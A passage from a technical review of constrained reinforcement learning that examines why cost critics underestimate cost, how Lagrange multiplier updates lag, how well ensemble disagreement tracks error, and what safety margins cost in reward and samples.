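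COX-Q then limits the length of the step. For example, if the cost limit is 25, the predicted cost is 22 and a full step would add 5, the agent takes three fifths of the step. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, the agent takes no step that would add more. These rules use the critics' average estimate, so the agent will explore too far if that estimate is too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't control the cost of exploration until the critics are reliable. As a partial safeguard, COX-Q shortens the longest permitted step when the measured cost of recent steps is too high.

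### Dropping the lowest cost predictions

COX-Q's five cost critics each predict a set of quantiles of future cost. The algorithm pools all the predictions, drops the lowest ones and trains every critic on the rest. For example, if two critics predict 0, 2, 10 and 0, 4, 14, the average is 5, and dropping the two zeros raises it to 7.5. If all the predictions agreed, dropping some would change nothing, so the increase is largest where the outcome is most uncertain. Unlike CAL's uncertainty term, this increase enters the training targets and can accumulate from state to state.

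Li and colleagues used this technique only in the speed-limit tasks. In the navigation tasks, costs are so sparse that dropping many predictions can hinder learning. There they kept all the quantiles in training and updated the policy and λ with an upper bound on the average cost of the worst half of outcomes, much as WCSAC does. This choice illustrates the objection to general pessimism, because a correction that works when cost signals are frequent can be too strong when they are rare.

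Training used ten random seeds per method. In the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q earned high rewards from little data and kept the cost of exploration below the limit. Its test costs fell to nearly zero, far below the limit. With the humanoid robot, none of the baseline policies moved fast enough to reach the speed threshold, so their near-zero costs there are weak evidence of how well they handle a limit. On five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, and clearly more on the two car button tasks and the box-pushing task. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit.

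### Time-outs in the driving tests

An agent can avoid collisions by staying still, so counting only collisions can favor overly cautious agents. Li and colleagues therefore also counted time-outs in their three driving scenarios. A time-out is a run in which the car neither crashed nor reached its goal within 60 seconds. For each scenario, the table lists the number of unsafe runs (collisions, road departures and severe traffic violations), then the number of time-outs, out of 2,000 test runs. The on-policy method combines PPO with the PID multiplier.

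| Scenario | On-policy | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 430 / 0 | 196 / 2 | 193 / 1 | 100 / 887 | 103 / 0 |
| Intersection | 214 / 0 | 53 / 0 | 24 / 1 | 19 / 12 | 14 / 0 |
| T-junction | 289 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 36 / 17 | 33 / 86 | 21 / 5 |

ORAC's overall rate of unsafe runs at overtaking was similar to COX-Q's, but 44% of its runs timed out. Of the runs that did not time out, 9% were unsafe, against 5% for COX-Q. During training, ORAC had 3,215 collisions and road departures in the overtaking scenario, 3,589 at the intersection and 3,837 at the T-junction, about two to three times as many as COX-Q.

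The comparison isolates the exploration rule, because Li and colleagues gave ORAC the same kind of critics as COX-Q and dropped none of the low cost predictions. We therefore can't use it to judge whether dropping them makes driving safer. Li and colleagues also trained each method only once per scenario, always with the same random seed, so bad luck could explain ORAC's 887 time-outs. However, COX-Q's advantage during training is large in all three scenarios.

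No method came close to meeting the limit. With a cost of 10 per unsafe event and a limit of 0.01, a policy that met the limit could have had at most about two unsafe runs in 2,000. COX-Q had 14 at best. Li and colleagues set the limit near zero so that the agent would stay over it and reward and cost would conflict more often. The tests therefore show which method reduces danger most, but not which can meet a limit.

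### Caution that rises with the multiplier

COP-Q, the later algorithm by Li and colleagues, makes the size of the increase depend on how much cost currently matters to the policy. It has several critics that each predict both reward and cost. With σ_c for their disagreement about cost and k for a constant, it raises the estimated cost by

kσ_c · λ/√(1 + λ²).

The increase is zero at λ = 0, about a fifth of kσ_c at λ = 0.2, and close to kσ_c when λ is large. When the errors in reward and cost are independent, the selection effect varies with λ in the same way, so the correction is strongest where selection does the most harm.

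The algorithm lowers the estimated reward as well, by

kσ_r(√(1 − ρ²) − ρλ)/√(1 + λ²),

where σ_r is the disagreement about reward and ρ is the correlation between the critics' reward and cost predictions. At λ = 1, this is 0.71kσ_r if the predictions are uncorrelated, but only 0.26kσ_r if ρ is 0.5. In that case, critics that predict more reward for an action also tend to predict more cost, and a full reduction for both would be too pessimistic. Li and colleagues report strong safety, with learning that is as fast as that of the baselines or faster. They warn that the correction becomes unstable when the correlation is close to 1 or −1, or when the critics disagree much more about one quantity than the other.

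The dependence on λ is also a weakness. If the critics underestimate cost, λ can fall to zero while the policy is still over the limit, and the increase then disappears. When errors are negatively correlated, selection still pushes the cost estimate down at λ = 0, but COP-Q adds nothing to offset it.

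## Whether low cost estimates are the main cause, and whether critics know when they are wrong

Most of the remedies so far assume that policies exceed the cost limit because their critics underestimate cost. But policies could also exceed the limit because the multiplier reacts too slowly or because exploration ignores cost. Remedies based on ensembles also assume that critics disagree where their estimates are wrong, but recent tests cast doubt on this assumption.

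### A multiplier that reacts late

Stooke and colleagues blame the rule that updates the penalty weight λ. The standard rule adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising while cost is above the limit d and peaks only when cost has come back down to d. The penalty is therefore largest just when the policy no longer needs to reduce cost. Cost falls well below the limit, λ shrinks, and cost rises again. In their plots, λ lags cost by a quarter of a cycle. This can happen even with a perfect critic. Convergence proofs for the basic method also assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

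Their PID rule adds two terms to the running total of violations. If the limit is 25 and cost is 40, 35 and 30 in three successive rounds, the running total is 15, 25 and 30. With a weight of 0.01 on that total, the penalty multiplier λ is 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30, so it keeps rising even as cost falls toward the limit. A proportional term that adds 0.02 times the current excess makes λ 0.45, 0.45 and 0.40, so the penalty starts higher and falls by the third round. A derivative term adds to λ whenever cost is rising, so it can increase the penalty before cost reaches the limit.

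On a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the swings at all four limits tested, from 50 to 200. It also reduced the total excess cost in four tasks, except when the weight on the running total was very high. Raising that weight alone could also remove the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and reward fell. These runs changed only the rule for λ, so they are good evidence that a multiplier that responds late causes violations.

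Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, reach the same diagnosis. Whenever the policy is over the limit, their algorithm adds to λ an immediate correction of

f × excess / g²,

where f is a fraction set by the designer and g measures how sharply cost changes with the policy's parameters. With f = 0.3 and an excess of 10, the correction is 0.12 for g = 5 but only 0.03 for g = 10, so the policy doesn't overshoot where a small change has a large effect. On nine tasks with a limit of 25, CSPO's final cost was below the limit every time. PPO-Lag, which is the same algorithm with f = 0, was over the limit on four. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that their correction needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to get when costs are sparse. A faster multiplier therefore still depends on the critic.

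### Which signal drives the multiplier

How much damage a low critic does depends on what λ responds to. The algorithms' pseudocode and descriptions show that they differ.

| Algorithm | Signal that updates λ |
|---|---|
| CAL | Critics' upper confidence bound, averaged over stored steps |
| WCSAC, ORAC | Critic's estimate for the worst outcomes |
| COX-Q (navigation tasks) | Critics' upper bound for the worst outcomes |
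| PID Lagrangian | Measured, undiscounted cost of the current policy's episodes |
| CSPO | Measured cost of the current policy's episodes |
| USC | Measured cost of each episode |
| SAC-Lag | Critic in some versions, measured cost in others |

Adding up the basic multiplier updates, with λ starting at 0, gives a bound after T updates:

average true excess ≤ average underestimation + λ/(ηT).

Here underestimation means the true cost minus the signal used to update λ. The first term on the right is the critic's contribution and the second is the multiplier's delay. If λ is updated using measured cost, the first term is only sampling noise, however wrong the critic is. In that case, if λ has reached 1 after 1,000 updates with η = 0.001, the average excess is at most 1. If λ is instead updated using a critic whose estimates stay 5 too low, the average excess can remain at 5 indefinitely. The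 bound limits only the average excess, so the cost can still oscillate around the limit even when λ is updated using measured cost.

The final costs in *CSPO* fit this pattern. Averaged over the nine tasks, they were 25.1 for PPO-Lag and 25.4 for the PID Lagrangian method, almost exactly at the limit. Yet Gao and colleagues found that the PID method's critics consistently underestimated cost. Those low estimates evidently caused little lasting excess cost overall, although one task ended at 32.7. CPO, which keeps no running total of past violations, averaged 28.2 on the four navigation tasks. Critic errors could persist in CPO, but so could errors in its approximate solution for each update.

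Even when λ is updated from measured costs, a critic can still give the policy wrong information about which actions are costly. Suppose the delivery robot's critic estimates the cost of fast driving as 30 instead of 40. When λ was updated from the critic's estimates, the robot's true cost was 32.5. With measured costs, λ rises to 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the robot drives fast in half of its runs, at the correct cost of 25. But if the critic estimates the cost of fast driving as 10 or less, no value of λ makes careful driving score higher. The robot then drives fast all the time while λ grows without limit.

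Even when λ can compensate, the policy may lose reward. For example, the robot might have a second fast route with the same reward of 10 and a true cost of 50, which the critic estimates as 30. If the critic estimates the first route's cost correctly, the robot will prefer the second. It can take that route in only 37.5% of its runs before the measured cost reaches 25, so it earns 6.25 instead of the 7 it would earn using the first route.

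A constant error does even less harm in on-policy methods that compare actions by their advantage, c + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the critic's estimate for a state. If every V is 5 too low, each advantage rises by (1 − γ) × 5, or 0.05 for γ = 0.99. All actions gain the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. Only errors that differ between states can distort it. As those errors change during training, λ has to readjust, and the policy may exceed the cost limit until it does. On a graph, a violation that the critic's errors caused in this way would look like the result of a slow multiplier.

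### What the ablations separate

Wu and colleagues tested each half of CAL by switching off the other. Without the uncertainty term (k = 0), the policy still exceeded the cost limit at the end of training on PointButton2 and CarButton1. The quadratic penalty was still active in those runs, so the weight on cost could adjust quickly, which suggests that the lasting excess came from cost estimates that were too low. Without the penalty (c = 0), cost swung severely, which reduced reward and compliance.

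These results are less decisive than they look, because an uncertainty term also acts as a safety margin, which reduces violations whatever their cause. Another comparison favours the multiplier explanation. On Hopper and PointButton2, CAL with k = 0.5 had far fewer violations during training than a version with a much larger k and no penalty. Extra pessimism did not make up for losing the damping that the penalty provides, so both causes seem to matter in CAL.

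Li and colleagues tested the effect of exploration by comparing COX-Q with two variants on four tasks. One variant kept COX-Q's critics but dropped optimistic exploration, and the other explored by ORAC's rule, which doesn't limit cost. In the speed-limit tasks, both exploration rules raised the cost incurred during training, but COX-Q's rule kept it below the limit. Exploration that ignores cost is therefore a cause of exceeding the cost limit in these tasks.

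In the navigation tasks, all three versions performed about equally. The rule for resolving conflicts between reward and cost rarely applied, since conflicts arose in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on the box-pushing task. The policies exceeded the limit early in training while their critics underestimated cost, so Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is "the major bottleneck" when costs are sparse.

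Their test rules out exploration as the main problem in these tasks. It doesn't test whether a slow multiplier is the problem, though COX-Q's quadratic penalty makes that less likely. One unit of excess cost per episode is 0.1 on the critic's discounted scale, and with c = 10 it immediately adds 1 to the weight on cost if the critic's estimate reflects it. Another explanation is harder to rule out: even with a perfect critic, an untrained policy may hit obstacles until it learns to steer. The early underestimation and the early violations both fade with training, which is consistent with either critic error or an untrained policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also blamed early critic errors for the failures that remained with Conservative Safety Critics.

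Gao and colleagues make the broadest claim, that underestimating costs is a key cause of violations across constrained methods. But in their test of constant extra costs, adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, which suggests that low estimates are not the only cause.

None of these ablations changes only the signal used to update λ. A direct test would do so within one off-policy algorithm. Half of the runs would update λ using the critic's estimate, and the other half would use the average cost of fresh test episodes with the current policy, converted to the critic's scale. Both halves would use the same critics, exploration and random seeds, and each would include runs with and without a damping term.

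If low estimates are the main cause, using measured costs should remove most of the lasting excess even without damping. If the multiplier's delay is the main cause, damping should remove most of the violations even when λ responds to the critic's estimates. If neither change helps much, exploration and misleading cost gradients are the likely causes, and further runs without exploration could distinguish between them. This experiment should be run in a simulator because the test episodes would also incur cost.

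### Errors that critics share

Disagreement among critics measures only how their errors differ. If four critics estimate a cost as 9, 10, 10 and 11 when the true cost is 20, they nearly agree, but each estimate is about 10 too low.

The next table shows how much this matters for four critics whose errors each have a standard deviation of 2. The last column gives the value of k at which the uncertainty term matches the typical error of the critics' mean.

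| Correlation between errors | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the mean | Required k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.92 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.99 | 11.5 |

As the critics' errors become more correlated, their estimates get closer together, but their mean becomes less accurate. CAL's usual k of 0.5 is roughly right for independent errors but much too small for strongly correlated ones.

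CAL's critics are likely to be correlated because the algorithm trains all of them on the same batch of stored steps at each update. The policy is then trained to choose actions with a low bound. The uncertainty term discourages actions on which the critics disagree, but nothing discourages an action whose cost they all underestimate by the same amount. The errors that remain in the chosen actions' cost estimates may therefore be mostly shared. Shared errors would explain why CAL's bound failed early in training on PointButton2.

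*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared errors in ordinary reward learning, where two critics rank candidate actions. It adds a fixed minimum to the uncertainty, which therefore can't vanish when the critics agree. In a controlled test, each critic had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the noise in their mean was about 0.035, below the minimum of 0.05. The method also passed its checks when the critics shared some of their noise.

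Under a cost limit, such a minimum would be a fixed safety margin (κ) added to the ensemble's variable margin. To set it, a designer would need to know the size of the shared error. Zou and colleagues knew the noise in their test because they had created it, but in a real task a designer can't determine the shared error from the ensemble's disagreement.

### Separate training targets

Training targets can also make critics too similar. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studied offline agents that lower their reward estimates according to how much an ensemble of critics disagrees. It compared critics that each learn from their own predictions with critics that all learn from one shared, pessimistic target. The same argument applies to cost, except that pessimism means raising the estimates.

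A shared target can turn pessimism into optimism. Suppose the critics' estimates have a spread of 1 for one action and 3 for another, and the network generalises so that raising the second action's target by 1 lowers the prediction for the first by 0.4. With shared targets, the algorithm adds each action's spread to its target, and the network then generalises from the raised targets. The net change to the first action's prediction is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so its "pessimistic" cost is lower than the plain estimate. With separate targets, each critic passes on its own error, and the algorithm computes the spread afterwards. If the two actions' errors are independent, the first action's spread is √(1² + (0.4 × 3)²), or about 1.6, and a spread can never be negative.

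Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics and small random datasets, and found at least one such reversal in 221 of them. On standard running tasks, four critics with a shared target based on their mean and spread did worse than no ensemble. On harder maze tasks, shared targets failed completely with 4 or 64 critics, while separate targets outperformed earlier methods. The two versions differ by two lines of code. Ensembles that need less computation because their critics share parts of one network were also unreliable in the mazes.

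More critics helped when the data were varied. On two datasets from the largest maze, going from 4 to 64 critics raised the score from 47 to 73 and from 58 to 71, but on the running tasks it made no noticeable difference. In the mazes, Ghasemipour and colleagues multiplied the standard deviation by 4 or 8, compared with CAL's 0.5. With four critics, a multiple of 4 would cover the typical error if the correlation were 0.92, and a multiple of 8 would if it were 0.98. They chose the multiples based on performance, not to measure correlation, but needing such large ones is at least consistent with highly correlated errors.

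CAL gives each critic its own target, so it avoids this flaw. COX-Q may still have it, because it pools its critics' predictions in training. Li and colleagues suggest keeping COX-Q's critics diverse by adding fixed random functions to them or by using ensembles designed for diversity.

However, separate targets can't make up for missing data. Ghasemipour and colleagues needed an additional penalty on unfamiliar actions when the dataset covered only a narrow range of behaviour, because an ensemble has no basis for predicting the results of actions absent from its training data. A cautious agent's data are similarly narrow, since it rarely takes dangerous actions.

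### How well disagreement predicts error

Ensembles are fairly good at detecting unfamiliar situations. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline learning, relies on their disagreement being low for data like the training set and high elsewhere. But the scale of the disagreement varies from task to task. UNIQ calibrates it before using it as a penalty, whereas a fixed k does not adjust for this variation.

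*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more support, from 18 control tasks with ten training runs each. Across tasks, early disagreement between a run's two critics accounted for 77% of the variation in how far the estimates of separately trained runs later diverged. Disagreement within a run is thus a useful guide to how much chance affects the result. But divergence between runs doesn't reveal an error they share, such as all ten underestimating cost by the same amount.

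The most direct evidence comes from *BCPPO* (2026), which tested ensembles of cost critics under controlled conditions. Gaps in the training data increased disagreement among the critics, but the amount of disagreement did not generally track either the prediction error or the probability of very high costs. The paper also proves that the measured spread stabilizes as the number of critics grows, assuming that their outputs are independent. This result does not apply unchanged to critics trained together. Even where it holds, adding critics measures their disagreement more precisely but does not measure their error.

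The link between disagreement and error also varies by task. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) reports the rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its squared error, which is 1 if both put all cases in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Far from the training data, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.85 across environments, and at a moderate distance it was as low as −0.09. These networks were not cost critics, so the figures show only how unreliable disagreement can be as a sign of error.

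*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found that it is difficult in practice to represent uncertainty with deep networks and to pass it from state to state. On a synthetic prediction task, a different type of network gave better calibrated uncertainty than a plain ensemble, so better designs may exist.

There is reasonably good evidence that ensemble members disagree more about unfamiliar actions, which is all that is needed to steer an agent away from them. But keeping a policy within a cost limit requires the uncertainty term to be at least as large as the error in the cost estimate, and none of these results shows that it usually is. A designer who relies on an ensemble to keep a policy within the limit should therefore check the ensemble's bound against measured costs.

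Researchers could test this for a cost critic by resetting a simulator to 200 states that the current policy visits, taking the policy's action in each, and running 100 episodes of 500 steps from there. That would take 10 million steps, as many as Gao and colleagues used to train an agent. The average costs would show how often the true cost is within the ensemble's bound, and whether the bound fails when the critics agree. The cases of agreement matter most because an uncertainty term offers the least protection in them.

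The researchers could then repeat the test with several ensembles, each trained on separately gathered data. If the critics within each ensemble agree but the ensembles disagree with one another, the error comes largely from the data that each ensemble's critics share, and training critics on different data should help. If all the ensembles underestimate the cost of the same actions by similar amounts, the error comes from the learning method or the sparse cost signal, and no measure of disagreement will detect it.

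## How much reward reliable feasibility costs

A reliably feasible policy gives up some reward because it stays below the cost limit d by a margin, and the agent needs extra data to be sure that it doesn't exceed d. The lost reward depends on how quickly the best achievable reward falls as the limit tightens, and the amount of extra data depends on how precisely the agent must estimate its cost.

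### The multiplier as a price

Let R(x) be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most x. If the cost limit is d, a margin of κ lowers the best achievable reward from R(d) to R(d − κ). For small κ, the loss is close to λκ, where λ is the best multiplier at d. The delivery robot's multiplier is 0.2, so a margin of 1 lowers its best achievable reward by 0.2.

For larger margins, λκ is only the minimum reward lost. An agent can follow the best policy for a limit of 15 in half of its runs and the best policy for a limit of 25 in the other half. Its average cost is then at most 20 and its average reward is the average of R(15) and R(25), so R(20) is at least that high. Tightening the limit from 25 to 20 therefore loses no more reward than tightening it from 20 to 15. The same argument works for any two limits, so the reward lost per unit stays the same or rises as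 the limit tightens.

The robot loses a constant 0.2 reward per unit of margin because it has only two behaviours. Suppose it can also drive at medium speed, earning 7 at a cost of 16. Under a cost limit of 25, its best policy mixes medium and fast driving and earns 8.125. Each unit of margin reduces the reward by 0.125 until the internal limit reaches 16. Below that, the best policy mixes medium and careful driving, and each unit reduces the reward by 0.5. A designer who tried a margin of 3 and extrapolated to 12 would expect to lose 1.5 but would lose about 2.6.

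### Mixing in a safe policy

A designer can bound the loss without knowing the shape of R. Take the best feasible policy and a strictly safe policy with a slack of φ, and follow the safe one in a share κ/φ of the runs. The average cost is at most

(1 − κ/φ)d + (κ/φ)(d − φ) = d − κ,

so the mixture meets the internal limit. The best policy for that limit earns at least as much as the mixture, which gives

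loss ≤ (κ/φ) × (best feasible reward − safe policy's reward).

When the robot has only careful and fast driving, a margin of 5 gives a bound of (5/15) × (7 − 4) = 1. This is exactly what the robot loses when its internal limit is 20. With medium speed available, the bound is usually too high:

| Margin κ | Estimate from the multiplier (0.125κ) | Actual loss | Bound from careful driving |
|---|---|---|---|
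| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.48 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 3.30 |
| 15 | 1.88 | 4.13 | 4.13 |

The safe policy in the argument can be any policy with a slack of at least κ, and a good choice tightens the bound. Medium driving has a slack of 9 and earns a reward of 7. If it is the safe policy and the margin is 3, the bound is (3/9) × 1.125, or 0.38, which equals the actual loss.

Bai and colleagues use the same mixture to prove their simpler bound of κ/φ. They scale rewards so that no policy earns more than 1, and they drop the safe policy's reward from the calculation. On that scale, with only careful and fast driving, the robot's best reward is 0.7 and its safe reward is 0.4. A margin of 5 lowers its reward by 0.1, while κ/φ is 0.33. The gap between the loss and the bound is widest when the safe policy is nearly as good as the best one, because the loss is then close to zero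 and κ/φ is unchanged.

### When the margin approaches the slack

Let φ be the slack of the safest possible policy. When the margin κ equals φ, only the safest policies meet the internal limit, so the agent gives up any extra reward a riskier policy could have earned. When κ exceeds φ, no policy meets the limit, so the multiplier λ keeps rising and training pushes the policy towards the lowest cost it can find, regardless of reward.

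The multiplier can become large even before that point. Subtracting κ leaves the safest policy with a slack of only φ − κ. The bound on the best multiplier has this slack in its denominator, so it grows as κ approaches φ. Bai and colleagues require κ to be at most φ/2, which leaves at least half of the original slack and keeps the sum of their multipliers at or below 2/φ.

A higher multiplier also strengthens the selection effect. In the earlier example of two equal actions with independent errors, the effect lowers the estimated cost by 0.14 at λ = 0.125 and by 0.50 at λ = 0.5. So if a margin moves the robot from the part of R where reducing cost loses little reward to the part where it loses more, the margin may also have to cover a larger underestimate.

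A strict limit leaves little room for a margin. If costs can't be negative, the margin can't be larger than the limit, so it is at most 25 for a limit of 25, at most 0.01 for the limit of 0.01 in the driving tests, and zero for a limit of 0.

### Lost reward in experiments

Bai and colleagues tested their margin on a simulated queue with one server and room for five customers. In each time slot, the agent sets the probability that the server finishes with a customer and the probability that a new customer arrives. It earns more when fewer customers are waiting. One constraint caps the average service probability at 0.3. The other stops the agent from keeping the queue short by turning customers away. Averaged over 200 runs, the policy with the margin met both constraints and earned a reward similar to that of the policy without it.

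The bound predicts this result because the margin was tiny. For these settings, the paper's formula gives a κ of about 0.0075, less than 4% of the assumed slack of 0.2. Such a small margin was enough because the agent had 100,000 samples for fewer than 100 state-action pairs. A margin of half the slack could have reduced the reward much more.

CAL's uncertainty term can cause a larger loss of reward. Wu and colleagues varied its weight, k, and found that larger positive values generally lowered cost in training and testing, but that too large a value limited reward. They plot learning curves but don't quantify the lost reward.

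The earlier robot example gives a rough idea of the size of this loss, which shrinks only if the critics come to agree. The standard deviation of the four critics' estimates fell from 3.7 to 0.7 with further training. If the critics disagreed by the same amount about every behaviour, the uncertainty term would act as a uniform margin. With each unit of margin reducing reward by 0.2, the robot would lose 0.37 at first and 0.07 later for k = 0.5, and 1.5 and then 0.28 for k = 2.

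Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off for c, the strength of CAL's quadratic penalty. Raising c reduced swings in performance but made reward grow more slowly. When c was too large, the penalty pushed the policy back so strongly at the edge of the conservative set that the set expanded very slowly.

### Penalties above the calibrated value

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change λ without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the simplest form of LARA, the model generates several answers to each prompt. A reward model and a cost model score them, as in Safe RLHF, and the user receives the answer with the highest reward − λ × cost.

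LARA chooses λ in advance, using sampled answers to a small set of prompts. In the underlying theory, raising λ never raises the expected cost, so a binary search can find the λ at which the expected cost equals the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the model has written three answers to a typical prompt:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
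| Frank | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | −1 |
| Careful | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2.4 | 8 |

With no penalty, the user gets the frank answer, which exceeds the limit. With a multiplier of 0.6, the user gets the careful answer, which meets the limit. With a multiplier of 2, the user gets the refusal, which sacrifices three units of helpfulness for slack that the limit doesn't require.

Chittepu and colleagues found this pattern with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Multipliers below the calibrated value broke the limit, while higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated value for the Llama model was 0.6. In a further test on 1,024 prompts with separate scoring models, raising the multiplier λ to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only marginally less harmful.

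When GPT-4o-mini rated answers to the same prompts, its ratings hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings both reflect a single impression of quality. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether users would notice the lost helpfulness.

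They also suggest adding a margin to λ itself by repeating the calibration on resampled sets of prompts and using a value near the top of the resulting range. This gives up some helpfulness to protect against a calibration set that happens to contain unusually harmless prompts. They don't prove a guarantee for this method.

### When a cautious agent earns more

R(d) and R(d − κ) are the best rewards an agent could earn, and a trained agent usually falls short of both. Suppose that without a margin, the robot trains unsteadily and earns 5.5, which is 1.5 below its best possible reward of 7. A margin of 5 lowers the best possible reward to 6, but if the robot then trains steadily and falls only 0.3 short, it earns 5.7. Steadier training reduces the shortfall by 1.2, which outweighs the 1 lost to the margin.

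Some earlier results fit this pattern. WCSAC with α = 0.9 got more reward than SAC-Lag in the task with one fixed danger zone. CAL got more reward than the off-policy baselines when data were scarce, and it produced the highest payments in the advertising trial.

These comparisons don't show that pessimism leaves reward unchanged. In CAL, much of the steadiness comes from the quadratic penalty. To measure how much reward is lost to pessimism, researchers would have to compare runs of one algorithm that differ only in k or κ, and measure the true cost as well as the reward. They would also need to check that the agent still completes its task, for instance by counting time-outs.

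### How precisely the agent must know its cost

With more data, the agent can use a smaller margin and lose less reward. How much data it needs depends on whether feasibility is relaxed or strict. Relaxed feasibility requires a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose cost is at most d + ε. Strict feasibility has the same reward requirement, but the cost must be at most d. In both cases, the agent may fail with a small probability that the designer chooses.

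The bound on lost reward explains why the strict goal needs more data. Consider episodes of H steps in which each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. The total rewards of any two policies differ by at most H, so a margin of κ reduces reward by at most κH/φ. To guarantee a loss of at most ε in every such problem, the agent must keep its margin at or below εφ/H and estimate its cost to about the same precision. For the relaxed goal, a precision of about ε is enough.

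The strict goal therefore requires H/φ times the precision. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, this takes H²/φ² times the data. For H = 10 and φ = 0.5, the agent needs 20 times the precision and 400 times the data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A small example shows why an agent that must reliably stay within its cost limit may have to give up reward. Suppose the limit is 5, the safe policy costs 4.5 and earns nothing, and the only alternative earns 10. If the alternative costs exactly 5, the agent should always use it. If it costs 5.1, the agent may use it in only five sixths of its episodes, and the best feasible reward is 8.3. An agent that can't distinguish 5 from 5.1 must risk either exceeding the limit or giving up 1.7 in reward. To keep the possible loss below 1, it must know the alternative's cost to within about 0.06. Under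 relaxed feasibility with ε = 1, it could always use the alternative in either case.

### Sample sizes with a simulator

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, turned this reasoning into theorems. Their agent has a simulator that can draw the next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, it needs a number of samples proportional to

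SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility, and

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²φ²) for strict feasibility,

apart from logarithms. In these results, φ is the slack of the safest policy. The ratio is again H²/φ², with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

Under relaxed feasibility, an agent needs about as many samples as it would with no cost limit, so allowing a small excess removes nearly all of the extra difficulty. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order as their upper bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They construct problems that differ only in a few transition probabilities and show that an agent with fewer samples can't reliably tell them apart.

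In the standard navigation tasks, the cost limit of 25 per episode is about 2.5 on the discounted scale for γ = 0.99, so the slack is at most 2.5. Discounted cost can reach 100, so the ratio would be at least (100/2.5)², or 1,600. This figure is only an indication, because these tasks have far too many states for the theorem to apply directly.

In Bai and colleagues' guarantees, by contrast, the algorithm needs about the same amount of data with and without a margin, because the sample size for relaxed feasibility is higher than necessary. Both sample sizes contain 1/φ², but Vaswani and colleagues show that relaxed feasibility doesn't require that factor.

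The worst case can also be far from typical. In the strict proof, Vaswani and colleagues first show that a margin of κ reduces reward by at most about 2λκ. The factor of 2 arises because the agent tightens the limit by κ and may also overestimate the best policy's cost by κ. They then replace λ with its largest possible value, which is proportional to H/φ. With the robot's multiplier of 0.2, a margin of 0.25 would reduce reward by at most 0.1. The robot could then meet the strict goal for ε = 0.1 while estimating its cost only to within about 0.25. This suggests that strict feasibility needs little extra data when the multiplier is small.

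Additional constraints may widen the gap between strict and relaxed feasibility. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) extend the method to m constraints in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. Their sample size grows in proportion to m for relaxed feasibility and m³ for strict feasibility, so going from one constraint to three multiplies the ratio of strict to relaxed sample size by nine. But they prove no lower bound, and the m³ growth is probably avoidable. The sample size for Bai and colleagues' strict guarantee, which holds only in expectation, grows in proportion to m, although it depends more heavily on the discount factor.

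### Long-run averages

The same gap appears when the limit applies to the average cost per step over unlimited time. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) prove sample-size bounds proportional to SAM/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAM/(ε²φ²) for strict feasibility. M combines the time a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour with a measure of how much the starting state affects its totals.

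Here φ is the slack per step, so the ratio 1/φ² is equivalent to the earlier H²/φ². A slack of 0.5 over ten steps is 0.05 per step, and 1/0.05² is again 400. Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds with the factor 1/φ², so the factor is unavoidable under strict feasibility in this setting too. For the part of M that comes from settling time, their lower bound covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

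Their strict guarantee has a practical weakness because the algorithm returns a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one at the start and follows it forever. If the delivery robot drew fast driving from an even mixture, it would incur a cost of 40 in every run, although the mixture's expected cost is 25.

### Sample sizes without a simulator

A robot in the real world can't choose which state to sample next. It has to reach a state by acting, which might be expected to make learning harder. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that it adds little to the required data. Their agent learns only by running episodes of H steps, and it needs about

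SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, and

SAH⁵/(ε²φ²) episodes for strict feasibility.

The lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues still applies, because an agent with a simulator could imitate these episodes one step at a time.

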